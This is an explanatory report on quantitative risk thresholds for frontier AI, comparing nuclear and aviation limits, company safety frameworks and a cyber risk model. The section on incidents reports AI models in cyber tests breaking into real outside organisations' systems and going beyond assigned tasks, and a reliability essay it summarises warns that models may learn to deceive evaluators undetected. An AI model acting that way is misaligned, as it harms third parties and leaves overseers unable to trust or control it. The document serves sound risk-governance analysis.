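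Some regulators set limits by comparing a technology's risks with those people already accept, such as driving, or with those of a competing technology. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission compared nuclear power with coal. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, recommended an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year for nuclear power, about the level of everyday risks. His design target was 10⁻⁸, roughly a hundredth of the smallest risk people face from natural hazards. This approach is awkward to apply to AI because drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, whereas an engineered pandemic could kill people who had never used AI.

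Most regulators have copied limits from other industries or countries. This has led to some agreement on individual risk, for which many regulators use 10⁻⁶ a year, but none on societal risk. According to a survey that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 people ranges from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹¹, a factor of 100,000. Under a British limit for transporting dangerous substances, 10⁻⁶ is acceptable, while under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, even 10⁻⁹ is unacceptable. The limits may differ partly because they cover different amounts of activity. Still, anyone copying a societal limit for AI can find a precedent for almost any level of strictness.

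Few regulators have based a risk limit on costs and benefits, but shipping regulators have. They estimated the benefit society receives for each death in aviation, using company revenue as the measure, and applied the same ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues think AI may need a cost-benefit analysis because its benefits may be unlike those of any other industry. But revenue would be a poor measure of those benefits, since it may leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery. The analyst also has to decide how much a life is worth, how much weight future generations deserve, and whether it is worse to block a safe model or release a dangerous one.

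Many industries reduce the role of cost by setting two limits. Above the higher limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two, the operator must keep reducing the risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The British nuclear regulator sets these limits at an annual risk of death of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁶ for a member of the public.

None of these industries can kill everyone, and their limits give odd results when applied to a technology that might. Let p be the yearly chance that AI causes human extinction. Each person's yearly risk is then at least p, so an individual limit of 10⁻⁶ caps p at 10⁻⁶. With some 8 billion people alive, that cap still allows about 8,000 expected deaths a year and a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction over a century. Under an individual limit, this risk counts the same as 8,000 separate deaths every year, which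 humanity would survive.

A societal limit would be far stricter. The most lenient figure in the survey, 10⁻⁶ a year for 1,000 deaths, allows 0.001 expected deaths a year. Applying the same limit on expected deaths to extinction would cap its annual probability, p, at about 10⁻¹³. Neither calculation includes the future generations who would never be born.

### Proposals so far

Researchers have published more advice on how to choose a limit than actual limits. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, Behrens and Özcan compare AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. The table lists their work alongside the other main proposals.

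| Proposal | Number for AI | Unit | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behrens and Özcan | None | None for AI; cites reactor failures per reactor-year | Governments commonly define acceptable risk in other dangerous industries |
| Koessler and colleagues | None; X and Y stand in for values | Likelihood and severity of harm | A limit fixed in advance makes it harder to excuse a risk afterwards |
| Campos and colleagues | 10% a year, as an example | Probability times severity, per year | Without a fixed limit, risk can keep rising as models improve |
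| Raman and colleagues | None; x% and y% stand in for values | Mostly capabilities compared with existing tools | Limits should err on the side of safety when data are scarce |
| Anterola and colleagues | $1 billion a year for cyber harm, as a reference point | Expected yearly harm that AI adds | A common unit lets outsiders compare companies |

The 10% in the table is the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure, and it would allow such an event about once a decade. Campos and colleagues offer it only as an example of a limit that could be set before anyone can measure severity well. "Damage" could mean anything from a brief power cut to a regional blackout, so the figure cannot be compared with limits such as 10⁻⁶ for 1,000 deaths. They also misread aviation's certification figure of 10⁻⁹ as a limit on all catastrophic accidents.

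Anterola and colleagues take the $1 billion reference point from California's law, where it refers to a single incident, and compare it with a yearly total that consists mostly of small frauds and malware infections. They acknowledge this mismatch in units. A model could exceed the reference point without ever causing a catastrophe as the law defines one.

Raman and colleagues leave their numbers blank, but they describe the safety margins they want. If a model becomes dangerous when it matches human experts on weapons, they would set the threshold for open-weight models well below that level, perhaps halfway to it. They would also set some thresholds without counting on the developer's safeguards, which users can often get around. But they warn against calling every measurable increase in capability intolerable, because that would punish developers for testing carefully.

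In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of a highly advanced system, as physicists had calculated before the first nuclear test the chance that it would ignite the atmosphere. A company that did so would still need a risk limit to compare its estimate with.

### The charge that AI limits are too weak

*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) argues that AI companies and AI safety organisations are replacing the strict limits of the nuclear era with weaker ones. It says the companies use an alleged arms race with China and speculation about extinction to justify rapid adoption, including by the military. The paper contrasts this with Starr, who proposed bounds of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ even during a real arms race. Starr also held that in a democracy technologists should measure risks and let society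 decide which are acceptable.

Khlaaf and Myers West also object to the companies' vocabulary. In safety engineering, a "safety case" is an argument that a system meets a limit already set for a particular use. They criticise Google DeepMind for using safety cases to set the limit itself. Engineers also grade protective systems numerically, and a system at the highest of four standard levels may fail no more than once in every 10,000 times it is needed. A promise that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe" includes no comparable limit to test against.

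Their evidence shows more clearly that AI limits are vague than that they are weak, because nobody can tell whether a promise without a number is stricter or looser than 10⁻⁴. Their history is also somewhat idealised, at least for aviation, where EUROCONTROL relied on experts' judgement for a crucial input. But those experts worked for a public body that did not profit from looser limits, whereas AI companies can.

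### What the EU and the leading companies require

The EU's Code of Practice gives developers of general-purpose models a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. The final version, published in July 2025, calls for risk tiers defined by a model's capabilities and for a safety margin, and developers may add risk estimates. The Code sets no probability limit, so each company decides what risk is acceptable and must justify its choice. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law, but kept its older *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

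The three leading companies use similar language for their lower biological thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) refers to models that could "significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use weapons with catastrophic potential. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) refers to "meaningful" help for novices. Google's 2025 framework comes closest to a risk threshold because it refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", but it gives no figure for "severe". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is still based on capability levels.

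None of these thresholds specifies a probability of harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" are too imprecise to enforce consistently. Anthropic has had the same difficulty. According to Anterola and colleagues, it wrote in April 2026 that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the company's lower biological threshold.

Anthropic's policy contains some numbers, but they measure capability rather than risk. AI meets the policy's threshold for automated research if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if it seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. At each threshold, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For biological weapons, they would have to argue that users will not become "significantly more likely"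 to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic has also retreated from an earlier commitment. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the first version of the company's policy aimed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level, and that the company promised to pause if it could not. Since February 2026 Anthropic has separated its own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations if other companies don't. It argues that if one careful company paused, the least careful would set the pace of development. The argument has some force, but under this approach no company is bound to an absolute level of risk.

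In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that a coming model, Astra, had reached the company's highest cyber threshold. Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Revising a threshold as models reach it could make it easier to meet, which is also the danger in the North Atlantic's review of its own target.

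### Who should set the limit

Most of these writers want governments to set the limit. Companies receive much of the profit from a new model while the public bears much of the risk, so companies have a reason to judge high risks acceptable. Koessler and colleagues call regulators "the most legitimate actors" to set the limit, and Campos and colleagues want them to use democratic procedures. In a survey of AI experts that Raman and colleagues cite, between 51% and 78% agreed that third parties should set such thresholds. Anthropic also thinks third parties should probably decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

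Governments also have information that companies lack, such as intelligence about which groups want to attack and how capable they are, while developers know what their models can do. A regulator would need both kinds of information, and enough expertise to check a company's risk estimates or make its own. Until regulators are ready, Campos and colleagues want each developer to publish an explicit limit, consult the public about it and justify any departure from the norms of other industries. Companies now choose a limit implicitly whenever they release a model, and publishing it would at least open that choice to criticism.

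Publishing the limits would not by itself make them consistent. Anterola and colleagues point out that California penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, not for missing a shared minimum, so a company with a lax framework is less likely to be penalised. National limits could also differ, and Raman and colleagues note that damage a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic for a poor one. In aviation, states agree through ICAO on common targets for airspace that none of them owns. No international body yet has that role for AI.

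## Estimating AI risk and acting on the estimate

### What testing can prove

Software engineers faced the problem of proving very low failure rates long before AI companies did. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) and *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) both concluded that testing alone cannot show that software meets the 10⁻⁹ failures per hour that regulators expect of an aircraft's most critical functions. By the rule for zero observed events, showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years on one computer.

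Butler and Finelli also rejected a popular shortcut, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote among the versions decides each output. The reliability calculation holds only if the versions fail independently, and experiments had shown that programs written by different people tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Aircraft certifiers judge software by how carefully the developers specified, wrote and checked it, and do not ask for a measured failure rate.

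Test hours are easier to collect for AI. A company that ran a million copies of a model at once would reach 3 billion hours in about four months. But test hours have to resemble real use, and for AI they mostly don't. A flight computer does one job under conditions that engineers can list, whereas people use a general-purpose model for tasks its developer never considered. Some users want to cause harm. They search for an input that defeats a safeguard and then use it repeatedly, so a failure that random testing would find once in a billion attempts could happen on the first day. Copies of a model also share the same flaws, which violates the assumption of independence behind the 3 billion hours. Finally, developers replace their models within months, and a clean record for the old model is weak evidence about the new one.

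Participants at the 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris raised some of the same difficulties, according to OECD.AI's *Insights from the AI Action Summit* (2025). They pointed out that frontier systems are new, change constantly, have few past incidents to learn from and serve many purposes. Others replied that nuclear power was also new when people first discussed thresholds for it.

The reply has some force. The first full probabilistic study of American reactor accidents, published in 1975, drew heavy criticism, and in 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its support for the study's summary. But the study found that small leaks and operator errors contributed more to the risk than the huge pipe breaks that had worried regulators, and the accident at Three Mile Island later in 1979 began in much that way. However, nuclear engineers had failure records for pumps and valves, and a reactor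 stays much the same for decades, advantages that AI developers lack. AI's novelty is therefore a poor excuse for not estimating its risks, but the first estimates will probably be worse than the nuclear ones and go out of date sooner.

### How a risk model produces a number

When testing cannot settle the matter, analysts can build a risk model, a map of the steps from a hazard to harm with a probability attached to each step. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, did this for nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by states. Murray and seven of the co-authors work at SaferAI, a French non-profit organisation. The method has six steps:

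1. They define a scenario by its attacker, target and method. In one, a criminal group breaks into a small company through a flaw in its public software, steals and encrypts its data, and demands a ransom.
2. They divide the expected yearly damage into four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success.
3. They split the chance of success into stages, such as gaining access and moving through the network, using a standard catalogue of 14 attacker tactics called MITRE ATT&CK. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so they multiply the probabilities, each of which assumes success at the stage before.
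4. They estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI, using sources such as police and security-industry data, and an expert reviews the result.
5. They ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had an AI that could solve a particular test task. The tasks come from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws. For each factor and task, an expert gives a best guess, a highest and a lowest plausible value, and the probability that the truth lies between them.
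6. They fit a curve to each answer and draw values at random from all the curves, over and over. Each draw gives one possible figure for yearly damage, and the spread of the draws shows how uncertain the experts are.

The table uses invented numbers for an attack with five stages to show how small changes multiply.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 20 | 24 |
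| Chance of success at each stage | 60% | 70% |
| Chance that all five stages succeed | 7.8% | 16.8% |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected yearly damage | $31 million | $97 million |

None of the estimated inputs rises by more than 20%, but the expected damage triples. Errors in the inputs multiply in the same way.

### Results and objections

With the best AI of October 2025, the estimated risk was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing had the largest proportional increase. The estimates rose again for a hypothetical AI able to solve even the hardest tasks in both benchmarks. In some scenarios, AI mainly helped more attackers take part, and in others it made each attack more likely to succeed or more damaging.

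In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large companies and espionage by states, AI appeared to reduce the risk. The estimators reasoned that current tools would hinder such skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also found a statistical cause. The estimators gave narrower, more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline, and removing a long upper tail lowers the average even if the typical value stays the same.

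For eight of the nine scenarios, the only estimators were five imaginary experts played by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues approached 43 human cybersecurity experts and recruited nine, who estimated only the remaining scenario, ransomware against small companies. That exercise took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. Claude also estimated the ransomware scenario. Its probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts', but its figures for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

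The human answers had problems too. One expert, apparently overlooking the baseline, gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the value for attackers without it. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They hope publishing the figures will let other experts find the particular inputs they disagree with.

Critics have objected to the structure of the model as well as its inputs. It holds defences constant while attackers improve. It treats the four factors as independent, although a more profitable attack would attract more attackers. It also uses hacking puzzles to predict success at phishing, which depends on deceiving people. An expert who directly estimated the total yearly damage from a new AI model could allow for all of this, and might be more accurate.

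SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that a total alone would not show which defences to strengthen. They have not yet compared the two methods. A comparison would be worth the effort, because a large gap between the answers would show how much of the estimate comes from the model's structure.

These results are hard to compare with a risk threshold for two more reasons. They cover only nine narrow scenarios, which is less than the total cyber risk from an AI model. They are also averages, whereas many proposed thresholds limit the chance of a single very large loss.

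Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, come closer to the kind of estimate a threshold needs. They surveyed cybersecurity experts and skilled forecasters about worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers. The respondents' median probability of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled when they assumed that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop elite techniques. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the added damage would plausibly run to billions of dollars a year, which is above the $1 billion reference point that Anterola and colleagues use for all AI-enabled cyber harm. A very rough estimate can settle a decision if it is far enough from the limit, but this one depends on an assumption about what AI will enable and comes from a pilot survey.

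The most extreme scenarios have the least evidence behind them. A 2026 report by van der Merwe, listed in GovAI's *Threat Modeling* series, is about a catastrophic cyberattack on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to cut off around 100 million people for roughly a week, 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid has caused. Aviation analysts also extrapolate, but they start from many height measurements.

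### What engineers in other industries recommend

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that none of them relies on probabilities alone. Each also has deterministic requirements, which prohibit some events regardless of their estimated probability. In aircraft certification, for example, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, even if the failure's estimated probability is below 10⁻⁹.

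Touzet and colleagues want AI regulation to combine numerical risk limits with deterministic safety guarantees, as aviation does. They suggest one arrangement in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with preset limits. The deterministic guarantees are harder to copy. Engineers can show that an aircraft has a second hydraulic system, but developers do not design a neural network's internal workings piece by piece and cannot fully explain them. Touzet and colleagues therefore call for research into provably safe AI systems. Until that research succeeds, a numerical limit for AI would have to work without the guarantees that support such limits elsewhere.

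A former ExxonMobil reliability engineer reaches a bleaker conclusion in *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, a personal essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Industrial engineers usually have years of failure data and detailed models of cause and effect, while AI companies rely on benchmarks. The engineer also distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Training a model to pass tests for deception may teach it to deceive undetected, which turns an evident failure into a hidden one. The measured failure rate could then fall even as the system becomes more dangerous.

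The essay then compares AI risk with a famous limit set before the first nuclear test, when the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if the chance of igniting the atmosphere exceeded 3 in a million. In a 2023 survey, AI experts gave a median probability of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording, that AI would cause human extinction. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence and heavy investment in safety research could together reduce the risk by a factor of up to 1,000. A full 1,000-fold reduction from 5% would leave a risk of 0.005%, about 17 times Compton's limit.

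The engineer admits the comparison is loose, since the survey covers a whole field over an unspecified period, not one project in one year. The 5% is also an opinion, not based on a risk model. But the essay's request to the companies does not depend on that figure. Mature industries tell decision-makers how much risk will remain after all precautions, and the engineer knew of no major AI company that had published such an estimate.

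### Incidents as warning data

Aircraft collisions are too rare to count, so aviation's monitoring agencies study aircraft flying at the wrong height instead. AI incidents might be useful in the same way, and in 2026 Anthropic published enough figures to try the idea.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed in July that Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three outside organisations during tests. The instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic admits Claude isn't "perfectly aligned" after AI models went rogue* (2026).

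In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident in runs that the review had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other case as serious, according to its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

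| What is counted | Events | Total reviewed | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, first review | 3 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 47,000 |
| Runs involved, first review | 6 | 141,006 runs | 1 in 23,500 |
| Incidents, wider search | 4 | about 481 million transcripts | 1 in 120 million |
| Runs with unsanctioned actions, UK tests | 9 | 43 runs | 1 in 5 |

These rates differ so much mainly because the totals measure different things, and neither total gives a meaningful rate for the four break-ins. To calculate that rate, an analyst needs the number of runs in which the model had a live internet connection, just as calculating a collision rate requires flight hours. The 141,006 runs are those in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, not those in which it was connected. The 481 million transcripts are even less suitable because they include training runs and many tests that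 had nothing to do with hacking.

The British figure of 21% is based on the right kind of total, and its 95% confidence range is about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent. But it describes one model doing one kind of task without the public versions' safeguards, and it counts a broader class of behaviour than break-ins.

Even a reliable rate of AI break-ins would not be enough to estimate the risk. When an aircraft flies at the wrong level, analysts can calculate the chance of a collision from the traffic around it. Nobody can yet calculate the chance that an AI break-in leads to a catastrophe, which depends on the model's goal, what it can reach and how soon someone notices.

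Air traffic authorities never hear about many deviations, but an AI developer that keeps complete transcripts can search them again when it learns what to look for, as Anthropic did. For now, the incidents are more useful for finding causes than for calculating risk. The same outside partner had built all four tests in which Claude broke into other systems, and the British institute no longer allows internet access by default in its cyber tests. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small harms to improve later estimates. To be comparable, such data would need a shared definition of an incident and a count of the runs in which one could have happened.

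### How far a limit should bind

Koessler and colleagues argue that a risk threshold should inform decisions, not determine them, because the estimates are so uncertain. To set a capability threshold, a company would choose a risk threshold, then use a risk model to find the capability at which the estimated risk crosses it. If the risk model predicted that an AI able to solve a certain BountyBench task would push expected damage over the risk threshold, the company would make solving that task the capability threshold and could test for it directly.

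Under this proposal, a company could keep a capability threshold that is too lenient according to the risk model if the capability has large benefits or there are good reasons to distrust the estimate. This is sensible while estimates are poor, but it also lets the company disregard any estimate it finds inconvenient.

A limit fixed in advance gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate, and a risk model has many inputs it could lower. The model of the invented attack above has eight, counting each of the five stages as one. Reducing each input by 10%, which few reviewers would notice, cuts the expected damage by 57%.

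Koessler and colleagues suggest several remedies. Regulators could check the company's estimates or make their own, and could require more assessors, from more varied backgrounds and from outside the company. They could also have different people estimate each step towards a biological attack, from the idea to the release, so that no assessor controls the total. But whoever chooses the steps and combines the answers would still have a great deal of influence over the result.

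Many experts share the concern about incentives. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
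| A company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| Companies may play down risks to stay below a threshold | 1.44 |
| The lack of reliable methods for estimating risk is a challenge | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should not serve as a strict decision rule | 0.00 |

On average, the experts were exactly neutral about the strict rule. They were more willing to accept a halt triggered by a capability. The statement that companies should pause development when a model crosses a "red line", a capability unacceptable whatever the safeguards, scored 1.27. The survey gives only limited independent support to Koessler and colleagues' advice, because Schuett worked on both papers and the survey's questions drew on a draft of the earlier one.

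Aviation uses both kinds of limit. A proposed separation minimum has to meet the TLS before controllers may use it, but in airspace already in use, such as the North Atlantic, a missed target leads to investigation while flights continue.

A risk limit that forbids the release of any AI model exceeding it is clear and easy to enforce, but it is only as reliable as the risk estimate. Suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year and estimates can be wrong by a factor of ten either way. A model with a true risk of 1 in 2,000 could pass with an estimate of 1 in 20,000, while a model with a true risk of 1 in 50,000 could fail with an estimate of 1 in 5,000. Such a limit also gives the company the most to gain from a low estimate.

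A limit that triggers investigation makes false alarms less damaging and reduces the temptation to adjust the numbers. It works best for models that a company runs on its own computers, since the company can restrict or withdraw them if the investigation goes badly. It is a poor safeguard for open-weight models because nobody can recall them, so any investigation has to finish before release. Someone must also have the power to act on the findings. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing the limit could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, who might have the right to veto the release. Without such a veto, a company could investigate every model that exceeds the limit and still release it.
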